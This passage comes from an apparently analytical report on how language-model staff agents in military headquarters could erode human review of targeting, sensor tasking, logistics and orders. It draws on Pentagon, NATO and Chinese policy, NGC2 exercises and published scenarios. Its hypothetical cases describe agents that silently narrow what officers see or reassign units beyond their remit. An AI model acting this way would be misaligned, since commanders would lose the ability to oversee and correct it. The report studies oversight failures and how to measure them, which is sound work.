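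Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. In a speech in January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", by which he presumably meant AI that doesn't behave quite as intended. The audit did not look for abuse in command posts and found none. It found that the people who are supposed to slow projects down for good reasons are few and have little formal power.

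### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that companies accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and rejected changes that removed those safeguards. Trump then tried to end all federal use of Claude, and Hegseth moved to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage government systems. Anthropic sued, the Associated Press reports.

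Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth held that the Pentagon may use a tool it has bought for anything the law allows. His concern was reasonable, because a company that could restrict a system in the middle of a war could veto military operations without voters having given it that power. The June memorandum addressed this by ordering agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system that forces depend on or block its use. It also told them to bring in models from several vendors, so a refusal by one would matter less.

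The dispute matters less for staff agents than its publicity suggests. Anthropic wanted people to make the final decision to strike, but military planners were reportedly already using Claude to help prioritise targets before that point. Its conditions would have prevented the military from formally delegating a strike to a model, but a commander could still have approved one too quickly or seen only what the software selected. The argument that models are too unreliable to make the decision also weakens as they improve, although the principle that people should decide on force doesn't depend on reliability.

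### Britain, NATO and China

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from the British Ministry of Defence, requires human involvement suited to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The paper cites defending a ship against hypersonic missiles as a case where a person might react too slowly. Britain has therefore accepted much the same reason for delegation as the United States did with Phalanx.

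A later British directive, JSP 936 (2024), covers AI across defence. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it would apply to a staff agent that drafts orders even if no weapon were involved. It deals mainly with how the ministry develops, assesses and takes responsibility for AI, and much less with how long an officer should spend on a nomination. NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, also apply to AI generally. They call for clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. In 2025 NATO bought its own version of Maven about six months after setting out the requirement, and described this as one of the fastest purchases in its history.

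China has also endorsed human control in international talks on weapons. Its 2021 position paper calls on countries to keep relevant weapon systems under human control. A 2022 working paper lists five features of the autonomous weapons that China considers unacceptable, including that people have no control during the entire task and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon would apparently need all five features to be unacceptable, so almost any system with a working off switch would be acceptable under this test. The test would not cover a staff agent, because a staff agent is not a weapon.

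These are diplomatic texts, and outsiders can't compare them with the procedures of a Chinese headquarters, which are not public. Western texts are more detailed, but a Chinese officer can't use them to verify how American reviewers spend their time. So none of these documents does much to build the trust each side would need to keep its human reviews without fearing that the other had dropped them.

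### Whether the rules restrain tempo pressure

Rules can restrain a headquarters when they name a specific output and let only someone outside the unit under pressure waive the check. The Air Force did this in 2003 when it barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. The Pentagon's 2026 instruction on AI-assisted programming similarly requires a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions. It also requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A staff could keep a similar record for each target list, but no public rule requires it.

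Other rules have recorded decisions that armed forces had already made. The exemption for local defence entered American policy decades after ships began to carry automatic guns. The new targeting chapter may be an early example of this, since it describes a change that faster software has already made attractive. Some of the 2026 texts also add to the pressure by measuring speed and treating delay as a risk.

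The published rules probably restrain commanders from formally delegating a strike to an agent, because doing so would require senior approval or a change to the rules, and either would leave a record. The rules do much less to restrain an agent that tasks sensors or moves units. They barely address nominal approval, since no American text described here limits how many proposals an officer may approve in an hour.

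Such a limit need not require many officers. If each officer could approve at most 20 nominations an hour, or one every three minutes on average, a day with 1,000 nominations would require 50 hours of review, or seven officers on eight-hour shifts. Three minutes might not be enough to find an error like the one in Minab. Commanders would also need a way to suspend the limit during an attack on their own forces. But an officer who was falling behind could point to the rule, and the commander would then have to find more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

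A limit in the defence bill would also be harder to change than one in a directive, because it would stay in force until Congress voted to change it. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, and the June memorandum requires officials to reconsider this directive every year.

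## Which staff functions are most exposed

American rules restrict strikes more tightly than drone taskings or convoy moves, so pressure to act faster will probably affect some staff functions sooner than others. A function is exposed if that pressure is likely to leave nobody with enough time, information and authority to reject a bad output. No armed force has published the measurements needed to rank functions this way, so the order below is a judgment, and parts of it rest on little evidence.

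### The criteria

Six criteria seem to matter most, and four of them are fairly simple. A short deadline leaves less time for review, and a large number of items spreads that time over more decisions. An agent with write access can act without waiting for anyone. People are also more likely to skip a check that takes a long time. An officer can see at a glance that a shell's path crosses a helicopter's, but can't tell from a finished map that the agent has merged two vehicles into one.

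The other two criteria, closeness to a strike and whether a mistake can be undone, can each favor or discourage delegation. When a strike is minutes away, staff have less time to act, but commanders and lawyers also insist on a signature. Commanders have good reason to delegate tasks whose mistakes are easy to undo. When a mistake would be final, officers will probably still have to approve the action but will spend less time on each approval.

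These two criteria are therefore better at predicting how agents will come to act in a staff function than at predicting which functions are most exposed. Formal delegation is most likely where mistakes look reversible, while nominal approval is most likely where they are final. Upstream selection is most likely where the agent's main product is a choice of what to show people.

Adding up the six scores would be misleading, because one can outweigh all the others. For example, a planner with two months to examine a campaign plan is under little tempo pressure, even if the plan is hard to check.

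### The ranking

The times and volumes in the table are rough estimates for a large headquarters in heavy fighting. Armed forces have mostly not published what their agents are allowed to change, so the write-access column shows whether an agent would need write access to do the job without a person.

| Function, most exposed first | Time to decide | Items | Closeness to a strike | Write access needed | Can a mistake be undone? | Quick to check? | Likeliest route |
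|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fusing intelligence into one picture | Seconds | Thousands a day | Feeds every strike | Yes, to the map | Until someone acts on it | No | Upstream selection |
| 2. Sensor tasking | Seconds to minutes | Hundreds a day | A few steps away | Yes | The drone can go back, but the missed view is lost | The task is, the gap it leaves isn't | Formal delegation |
| 3. Target nomination | Minutes to days | Up to 1,000 a day | One step away | Yes, to the target list | Until the strike | No | Nominal approval |
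| 4. Strikes on fleeting targets | Minutes | Few, but in bursts | The strike itself | Yes | No | No | Nominal approval |
| 5. Matching weapons to targets | Seconds to minutes | Hundreds of options per problem | One step away | Yes, to assign the weapon | Until launch | Range is, risk to civilians isn't | Upstream selection |
| 6. Damage assessment | Minutes to days | One or more per strike | One step from a second strike | Yes, to the target list | Until the second strike | No | Upstream selection |
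| 7. Legal review of targets | Same as nomination | Same as nomination | One step away | Yes, to record clearance | Until the strike | No | Nominal approval |
| 8. Airspace clearance | Seconds to minutes | Dozens an hour | Comes just before firing | Yes | Until something flies or fires | Mostly | Formal delegation |
| 9. Changes to orders | Minutes to hours | Dozens a day | Varies | Yes | Not fully, once units move | Partly | Nominal approval |
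| 10. Logistics reallocation | Hours to days | Hundreds a day | Usually distant | Yes | Often, with a delay | Quantities are, purposes aren't | Formal delegation |
| 11. Deliberate campaign planning | Weeks to months | A few | Distant | No | Until the operation starts | No | Upstream selection |

Fusion is the most exposed function because it does badly on almost every criterion. It never stops, it involves more items than anyone could read, and a reviewer would have to go back to the raw reports to find an error. Davidovic also argues that a final human decision matters least in fusion.

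Strikes on fleeting targets rank fourth because everyone in the headquarters knows that these decisions are dangerous, published rules protect them better than they protect the other functions, and there are usually only a few at once. They would rank first if the list were ordered by the harm a single mistake could do.

The evidence is best for target nomination, which has wartime cases, and weapon matching, which the Air Force has tested. But most of it concerns software that is not known to be a language-model agent. There is almost no evidence for legal review or damage assessment, so their positions are little more than informed guesses. Legal review could belong much higher, because lawyers receive the same large number of targets as everyone else and a headquarters can't quickly train more lawyers. Damage assessment could also belong much higher if headquarters come to rely on it for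 immediate second strikes. Neighbouring rows could easily swap places, but campaign planning would leave the bottom only if commanders gave it much shorter deadlines.

### What the Army has connected

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype offers the best public view of what agents could access. It puts data on fires, supplies, airspace and troop positions into one shared layer that many applications can use. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) counts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in a single interface built around Anduril's Lattice. The 4th Infantry Division has tested NGC2 since September 2025, mostly in the Ivy Sting exercises, and the 25th Infantry Division has tested another version in Hawaii.

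In these exercises, software already handles much of the process between detecting a target and firing on it. The 4th Division trained a model to recognise old vehicle hulks on a firing range as tanks. *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* (Edwards, 2025) quotes the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, as saying that the identification "generates the fire mission", the request for guns to fire on a target. Ellis added that the model did well on single targets and that later tests would try several at once.

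A person still decides whether to fire. The commander reviews what the models nominate, then chooses whether to order the mission, according to *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) reports that a fire support officer sent missions to the guns at Ivy Mass, the division's large exercise in May 2026.

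The 25th Division's artillery tested a similar arrangement. Forward observers, the soldiers who spot targets, sent data from handheld devices into a shared platform and on to the artillery software. A fire direction officer then worked out whether, when and how to engage (Bailey, *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific*, 2026). In *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* (Bailey, 2026), a sergeant major welcomes the way data now "goes machine to machine", which spares soldiers from retyping it and removes a source of human error. A mistyped coordinate can kill people, but a soldier who retypes a grid reference may also notice that it lies inside a village, and the new process removes that chance.

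These connections increase exposure because an army that has built them needs very little more engineering to remove the person from the process. If the target, weapon and firing solution are in the same system and an officer only has to press "send", the remaining barrier to automatic fire is largely the rule that an officer must press it. The number of connected guns is also growing. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that the 4th Division went from one networked artillery system to six in an exercise early that year.

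However, few of the tools in these accounts are language-model agents. The tank recogniser classifies images, and the artillery software calculates trajectories. The exercises show which systems an agent could connect to but give little evidence of how well it would use them.

The NGC2 prototype is also far from running a battle by itself. In December 2025 its artillery software couldn't handle some of the missions it received, The Washington Times (2025) reported. About 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 to the Mojave Desert for an exercise in July 2026. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) describes overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that lacked data soldiers needed. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup. People who expect the system to fail will probably keep checking it, so the risk of lax review may be greater once NGC2 works well.

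The Army plans to deliver the system to the headquarters of I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, before the end of 2026, even if it is still imperfect. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll says in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest will win. A commander who believes this will see every review step as a delay that could make them lose.

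### Why sensor tasking may go first

Commanders tend to keep the decisions with the most serious consequences for themselves and delegate the rest. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, promises meaningful human control over "the highest-impact decisions". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would have a commander set the intent and keep authority over the mission while AI-enabled systems carry out parts of it. Its example is an uncrewed ground vehicle that takes a risk to save a soldier's life, and saving a life is a good reason to delegate.

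By this standard, moving a drone's camera is an obvious candidate. A single move hurts nobody, and the operator can reverse it.

The trouble comes from the combined effect of many moves. Suppose two valleys each hide eight launchers, and each drone flight finds half a launcher on average. An agent finds its first launcher in the northern valley and sends eight of the next ten flights there. On average, those ten flights will find four more launchers in the north and one in the south, so the commander's map will show five in the north and one in the south, though the valleys are identical. The agent's next plan will probably favour the north again, and the target nominations will too. Each flight was reasonable and reversible, and no officer decided to neglect the south.

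Human collection managers, the officers who allocate sensors, can fall into the same trap, but they usually have to take a drone away from someone who can object. Davidovic imagines an agent that is told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", sets its own surveillance sub-goals, and reorders them when a new radar track appears. A unit that loses its drone to this reordering might not find out until its feed goes blank.

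In one of the five command scenarios in Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains a naval map and picks its own sources, which combines sensor tasking with fusion. This creates a problem for testers as well as officers, because the agent consults different sources when conditions change. If its map is worse in bad weather, a tester can't easily tell whether the weather degraded the sensors or the agent chose the wrong ones.

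A headquarters could limit the damage fairly easily by reserving, say, one flight in five for places chosen by a person or at random, and by requiring the agent to log what each diversion left unwatched. The reserved flights would find fewer targets, so they would be among the first things a hurried staff would want to cut.

Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks networks, is already considering formally delegating small tasks to agents. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. The command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all work still has a human in the loop. But *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the command intends to widen the agents' autonomy gradually as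 they prove reliable. Eubank also said that every team of agents checks in with a human team daily. It is unclear whether people approve each output before it takes effect or review the day's work afterwards, and only the first would be a human in the loop in the strict sense.

Eubank claimed that an agent finished in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If a proper review needed only 5% of the officer's time, it would take about nine days, more than four times as long as the agent took. A board that wants to keep that speed will feel strong pressure to exempt the task from review.

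Network defence is unusually well suited to delegation because an intruder can spread in seconds. Axios reports that during recent NGC2 testing, monitoring tools automatically quarantined an application that was behaving oddly, and investigators then looked into whether someone had compromised it. The quarantine was reversible and probably wise. But a false alarm that quarantined the artillery software during an attack could stop the guns from firing.

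### Supplies, orders and plans

Richard and colleagues show how a harmless-looking reallocation of units can endanger an attack, even though logistics looks safer than targeting. In their scenario, an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. The other takes away the unit screening the main attack, which watches for the enemy and shields the larger force, an hour before the attack begins. This would leave the main force unprotected when it is most vulnerable.

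A tester who sorts outputs by type would put the two proposals in the same class and might examine only the harmless one. An overloaded officer could do the same, since both would appear as a line saying that a unit is moving. The officer would need to know what the screening unit was for, which is in the operations order, probably on another screen. In the scenario the agent only proposes the move. With write access and a standing permission to reassign units, it could also send the order.

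Restricting the agent to "support units" might not help if the database lists the screening unit as available. A better rule would refer to the plan, for instance by blocking any change to a unit with a task in the next 12 hours unless the operations officer agrees. Richard and colleagues describe software that can enforce such rules by checking each action when the agent tries to use a tool. The rule wouldn't slow the other reallocations. It would catch only dangers that somebody had thought of, which would have been enough in this case.

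Logistics still ranks low because its deadlines are usually long and staffs can correct many mistakes. An army may well formally delegate routine resupply to agents, but mainly to save labour rather than to keep pace with the fighting.

Changes to orders are riskier because they spread. In another of the scenarios, an agent turns strategic goals into guidance for lower headquarters and adjusts priorities as the campaign develops. A change of priority may reflect new intelligence, or the agent may have misunderstood what the commander wanted, and an outside observer can't tell which. Each lower headquarters rearranges its tasks to fit the change. If nobody intended the new priority, a brigade officer may still review the resulting order conscientiously and approve it, because the order is a sensible response to that priority.

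The coalition scenario bears on legal review. Each ally has its own agent and rules of engagement, and the agents send plain-language summaries to a shared orchestrator. In an invented example, one ally forbids strikes on bridges without a minister's consent, but a summary shortens this to "bridges need approval". A lawyer at the coalition headquarters might then accept approval from an officer who has no authority to give it. Richard and colleagues warn that national authorities would find it harder to exercise oversight in such an arrangement.

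Their planning scenario assigns the supply plan, the strike options and the use of sensors to separate agents, and an orchestrator combines the results. Each part can be sound on its own even if the three assume different troop positions or timetables. A planner with a month could compare the three and find the conflict, but one with an hour would probably read only the combined version, where the conflict may no longer be visible.

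Campaign planning is at the bottom of the table because planners usually have that month. The Army's research laboratory is testing a language-model planner, COA-GPT, that is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The tool doesn't shorten anyone's deadline by itself, but planning would move up several places if commanders started to expect a revised campaign plan every morning.

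All five scenarios are thought experiments, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested most of these problems in a headquarters.

### A launcher beside a farm

To see how the functions fit together, suppose a drone spots what may be a missile launcher beside a farm. The launcher will drive off between 10 and 30 minutes later, with every moment in that period equally likely. A rocket battery needs three minutes from order to impact.

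In the example, a second drone has also been watching a track behind the farm. One minute after the first sighting, a minibus full of people arrives by that track.

| Step | Staff without agents | Staff with agents | What human judgment can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the vehicle | 0:00 to 2:00 | 0:00 to 0:10 | Little, if the image is clear |
| Get a second view | 2:00 to 8:00 | 0:10 to 2:00 | Which place goes unwatched |
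| Combine it with other reports | 8:00 to 12:00 | 2:00 to 2:15 | Whether the reports concern the same vehicle |
| Write the nomination | 12:00 to 14:00 | 2:15 to 2:30 | What the commander learns about the farm |
| Clear the airspace and choose a weapon | 14:00 to 24:00 | 2:30 to 3:00 | How large an explosion to risk |
| Legal advice and decision | 24:00 to 27:00 | From 3:00 | Whether to strike, wait or look again |
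| Fire and hit | 27:00 to 30:00 | Three minutes after the decision | Very little after launch |

Without agents, the rocket arrives at 30 minutes, after the launcher has gone. The slow process does have one advantage, because somebody has to ask for the second drone at minute two. By then the officer using it has probably seen the minibus and can say so.

With agents, the second drone turns towards the launcher after 10 seconds, so nobody sees the minibus. At three minutes the officer receives two sharp images, a 92% confidence score, a recommended weapon and a note that no civilians have been detected. Everything on the screen is accurate. If the officer approves in 30 seconds, the rocket hits at 6:30 and may kill the people in the minibus.

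But the launcher will stay for at least 10 minutes, so the officer has four minutes, until 7:00, to decide without risk of losing it. Asking what the second drone had been watching and having one camera zoom out might take two minutes. The officer would then see the minibus and could choose a smaller weapon or wait for the launcher to leave the farm. After 7:00, each extra minute adds five percentage points to the chance that the launcher escapes.

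The agents have enabled a strike that was impossible without them and have left the officer time to check it properly. Whether the officer uses that time depends on what the headquarters rewards and on whether the officer knows the time exists. In reality nobody would know the launcher's habits this precisely, and the estimate of them might come from the same agent that proposed the strike.

The compressed timeline roughly matches the Army's own claims. During an exercise in Morocco in 2026, a lieutenant colonel told CBS News (*AI warfare is here*, 2026) that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes. A person approved the target and ordered the artillery to strike, but it is unclear how much of the three minutes that person had to decide.

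An officer in the 4th Division told The Washington Times that the time needed to check the airspace, nearby troops and the weapon had fallen from as long as 20 minutes to seconds. *When Seconds Count*, an official Army article (Ballew, 2026), reports a smaller proportional gain for airspace alone, from over 45 minutes to under five. The two figures probably measure different tasks. The airspace tool relies on physics-based calculation, which makes it easier to test and a better candidate for delegation than most functions in the table. It isn't described as a language-model agent.

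The four spare minutes disappear when the enemy moves several launchers at once. Suppose ten nominations reach one officer at 3:00. At two minutes each, the last decision comes at 23:00 and the rocket lands at 26:00, when there is an 80% chance that the tenth launcher has gone. At 30 seconds each, the last rocket lands at 11:00 and the chance is only 5%. If a second officer took half the list, both could keep the two-minute check, but the last launcher on each list would still have a 30% chance of escaping. With these numbers, a commander who wants to hit all ten will be strongly tempted to accept 30-second approvals, particularly if the launchers are about to fire at their own troops.

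Another way to gain time is to have a drone follow each launcher after it drives off, so the officer could decide later, perhaps when the launcher is on an empty road. This would take ten drones, and if an agent is assigning them, the officer's time to think will depend partly on where the agent sends them.

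## Early signs that review is giving way

Suppose the officer facing ten launchers spends two minutes on each on Monday and 30 seconds on each on Friday. The record shows ten approvals on both days. Formal delegation leaves an order or a software setting that an investigator can find, but nominal approval and upstream selection leave the same paperwork as proper review. To notice them early, someone has to examine how officers reach their approvals or, if working from outside, check whether a headquarters still has the people and rules that make review possible.

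### Inside a headquarters

A headquarters could take most of these measures from its own software logs.

| Sign | Measure | Direction that signals trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Minutes from opening a proposal to deciding, and whether the officer opened the underlying reports | Falls as volume grows | Proposals have become clearer, or officers more skilled |
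| Rejections and changes | Share of proposals that officers reject or alter | Falls towards zero | The agent has improved |
| Load | Proposals per officer in the busiest hours | Rises | Each item is smaller or simpler |
| Sign-offs removed | Number of people who must agree before an output takes effect | Falls | The lost signature duplicated another one |
| Batches | Share of approvals that cover several items in one action | Rises | The items are nearly identical, such as routine fuel requests |
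| Approval by default | Share of outputs that take effect because a time limit ran out | Rises above zero for consequential outputs | The rule covers only trivial tasks or incoming attacks |
| New write access | List of systems each agent can change | Grows | The agent can only save drafts or work in a test copy |

An average review time can hide rushed reviews. Suppose a cell with one officer on duty receives three nominations an hour for 20 quiet hours, and the officer spends ten minutes on each. During four hours of heavy fighting, the cell receives 60 an hour, and the officer spends one minute on each. The average review lasts 2.8 minutes, but 240 of the 300 nominations get only one minute.

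Each sign will often have an innocent explanation, so none is strong evidence by itself. If reviews get shorter but officers still open the underlying reports, they have probably just become faster. An innocent explanation is much less plausible when reviews shorten in the same month that loads and batches grow.

These measures would mostly miss upstream selection. To detect it, a headquarters would need to record how many options the agent discards for each one it shows and how often officers look at the discarded ones. Staff could also pick a few discarded options at random each day and ask an officer whether the agent should have shown them.

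### Why a high approval rate proves little

If officers never reject a sound proposal, the share they approve is

1 − e × c

where e is again the share of proposals that are wrong and c the share of those that reviewers catch. The approval rate rises when e falls because the agent has improved. It also rises when c falls because people have stopped looking.

Richard and colleagues argue that if officers approve almost every recommendation, the system has in effect taken over the decision. They want headquarters to log the reason for each rejection. These reasons show what the officer checked the proposal against. An officer who rejects a reallocation because the unit is screening tomorrow's attack has checked it against the plan, while one who cites a missing grid reference may have checked only the form.

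Logging rejections could also discourage them, as the counter-drone memo's requirement for signed explanations might. The columnist Joey Gagnard warns in The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* that punishing a commander who ignored an agent's advice and then lost would teach others to follow such advice blindly. A headquarters could reduce this risk by asking officers to explain a random sample of their approvals too.

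Even a good log can't show the errors that nobody noticed. Testers can estimate how common these are by planting errors in the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. The table shows two invented staff cells that approve the same share of real proposals.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Real proposals approved | 98% | 98% |
| Planted errors caught | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Rejections per 1,000 real proposals | 20 | 20 |
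| Estimated real errors per 1,000 | 22 | 100 |
| Estimated real errors approved | 2 | 80 |

Cell A catches 90% of planted errors, so its 20 rejections suggest that its agent made about 22 real errors. Cell B catches 20%, so its 20 rejections suggest about 100. Cell B has a much worse agent and much weaker review, but the two cells have the same approval rate.

These estimates assume that officers reject only bad proposals and that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Twenty is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 70% to 97% in Cell A and from about 8% to 42% in Cell B. A sample this size is enough to tell these two cells apart, but not a cell that catches 90% from one that catches 75%.

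Testers could also run the exercise in both quiet and busy periods. If Cell B caught 18 of 20 on a quiet night but only 4 of 20 during heavy fighting, the pace of fighting would be the likely cause of the drop. If it caught 4 both times, the officers probably need better training or better access to the evidence.

The planted errors have to be realistic. Richard and colleagues suggest testing groups of agents by altering a correct output to match one of 14 published types of failure, or by replaying a mistake from an earlier run. They want to see how errors spread between agents, but officers could be shown the same errors. In a live headquarters, the test could cause a wrongful strike unless the software stopped a planted nomination after an officer approved it, so it would be wise to start in exercises.

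### Why testing before use is not enough

A commander might hope to avoid all this by testing the agent thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Richard and colleagues examined how far existing methods allow this. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices.

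Three of these assumptions are that testers can, in advance, set bounds on the system's behaviour, specify its inputs, and know which other systems it will connect to. Another three are about stability. Testers assume that repeated trials measure the same underlying process, that old results stay valid until someone declares a change, and that the system's objective stays fixed. The seventh is that tests of separate parts are a good guide to how the parts behave together. The last is that a human operator can act as a control on the system.

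Agents weaken all eight. They choose their own sources, acquire new tools, and carry memories between sessions, so an agent can behave differently in December from how it behaved in testing in June, even if nobody has changed the software. The June results are still accurate, but they are no longer a good guide to how the agent behaves. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrow claims, such as that an agent stays within set limits in one particular role. They would treat fielding an agent as a continuing decision, with evidence that expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

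The paper considers how testers might recover the first seven assumptions but does not do this for human supervision. Doing so would require experiments on people, which were outside the paper's scope. It would also require knowing how reliable the agent is, because without that baseline nobody can judge whether an officer trusts the agent too much.

An operator can therefore be present without supervising. To supervise an agent, a person needs an accurate idea of what it is doing and is likely to do next, and the authority and time to stop it. Richard and colleagues cite decades of research in which people who only monitored a machine noticed its failures later, and then needed time to understand the situation before acting. People also pay less attention as a machine becomes more reliable. In studies of remote supervision, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of whether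 a person took over successfully, and often mattered more than experience.

The review relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already do better. But its point about supervision seems right, since an officer can sign the log without having met any of those conditions.

### Signs visible from outside

Outsiders can't see the logs, so they have to rely on cruder signs.

| Sign | Measure | Direction that signals trouble | Innocent explanation |
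|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Who starts an action, and whether a person approves or only monitors it | From approving to monitoring | The text describes a distant future |
| Contract requirements | Whether the supplier must log discarded options and block unapproved actions | Speed targets stay while these requirements disappear | The requirements are classified or in separate orders |
| Legal and civilian-harm staff | Number of reviewers relative to the number of targets | Falls | Their work has moved to other offices |
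| Exercise reports | Whether they give errors caught as well as time saved | Year after year, only speed | The armed force is keeping its error rates secret |
| Audit findings | Oversight posts filled, and plans to monitor systems in use | Vacancies and missing plans | The projects are at an early stage |

The clearest sign so far is the loss of civilian-harm staff. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased report described in Turse (2026), *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program* reports that the number of such staff across the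 whole department fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Some of these staff had acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

ProPublica says that Central Command's team went from 16 people to one, though other accounts give a lower starting figure. Suppose the team had to check all of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran campaign, and each member had 24 working hours. A team of 16 would have had about 23 minutes per target, while one person would have had 86 seconds.

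The Pentagon said it was moving the work into the combatant commands, according to a Czech summary of Politico's reporting on natoaktual.cz. That is hard to reconcile with only one post remaining at the command that was about to fight a war. A defence official also claimed that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. This could be true of some checks, but there is no public comparison of how many errors Maven and the former staff each caught.

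The cuts are evidence that the capacity for review has fallen, but not that tempo pressure was the cause. Officials told ProPublica that Hegseth regarded the programme's focus on civilians as "woke". In early 2025 he polled the top commanders about cutting it, and all of them objected. Central Command warned that losing its team would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. The commanders closest to the fighting wanted to keep these reviewers, which counts against the idea that commanders will always give up review for speed. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, which would partly reverse the cuts.

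The evidence on military lawyers is weaker. Hegseth fired Army, Navy and Air Force lawyers in 2025, and in March 2026 he ordered a "ruthless" review of the services' legal offices. According to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*, his stated aim was to free lawyers to advise commanders where "seconds and minutes count". The review includes operational law, according to natoaktual.cz's summary of a Military.com report. If it did move lawyers from administration into operations, legal review of targets could improve.

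The administration has moved dozens of military lawyers into temporary civilian jobs, such as immigration judge, and Republican lawmakers dropped a proposed limit on the practice (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). The legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is also leaving almost a year early, for what he called personal reasons (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*). None of this shows that fewer lawyers are reviewing targets. A bipartisan proposal would have the GAO study how the transfers affect readiness, which might provide useful numbers (Novelly, 2026, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*).

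The GAO's October audit found that most of the posts for responsible AI were vacant and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The working council that coordinates this effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority, and that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Those reasons are believable, but the vacancies still leave few people to notice a problem.

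An earlier GAO review found that the testing policies governing most weapons spending largely left out practices such as collecting users' feedback throughout development (MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*). Without that feedback, officers have fewer chances to report that they can't keep up. The policies for buying software covered these practices somewhat better, and the Pentagon probably buys most staff agents under those policies.

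Doctrine and exercise reports also show mild signs. The revised targeting publication of April 2026 predicts a move from approval to monitoring, and the published trials of planning tools report speed but not the share of errors that people caught. Signs in contracts are the hardest to see. Gagnard argues that the Pentagon should require software to log why it chose one course of action over another, but the contract terms for Agent Network and Thunderforge are not public.

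### What has not appeared

There is no public evidence that any armed force has declared that a language-model agent may approve strikes. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 report on the size and composition of the American armed forces, describes Pentagon strategy documents as leaving decisions to military leaders and authorised personnel. There is also no public sign that any headquarters lets target nominations take effect when a time limit runs out. The closest development is Army Cyber Command's board for deciding which small tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

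It is not known whether most of these signs are present inside any headquarters. By early December 2026, no armed force had published figures over time for how long officers take to review a staff agent's work, how often they reject it or how much each officer has to review. Nor had any published a list of the systems such an agent can change. The account of 20-second checks in Gaza comes from testimony about a different kind of software, and the best data on approvals come from programmers.

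An order that let an agent approve strikes would need many people to carry it out, and some of them would probably talk, so the lack of any report is moderately good evidence that no such order exists. But a review can shrink from three minutes to 20 seconds without anyone writing it down, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence that approval is still more than nominal. The outside evidence is also almost entirely American, partly because the United States has public auditors and a press that can find sources in the Pentagon, so a lack of reports about a Chinese headquarters isn't reassuring.

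### Measures that could hold the line

A minimum review time is the simplest rule to write. If officers had to spend three minutes on each nomination instead of 30 seconds, a headquarters would need six times as many of them to keep the same pace. With one officer, 60 nominations would take three hours instead of half an hour. That delay hardly matters for bridges, but a launcher near the end of the list would have moved by the time the officer reached it. The rule also wouldn't guarantee attention, because an officer could leave a nomination open for three minutes while doing something else.

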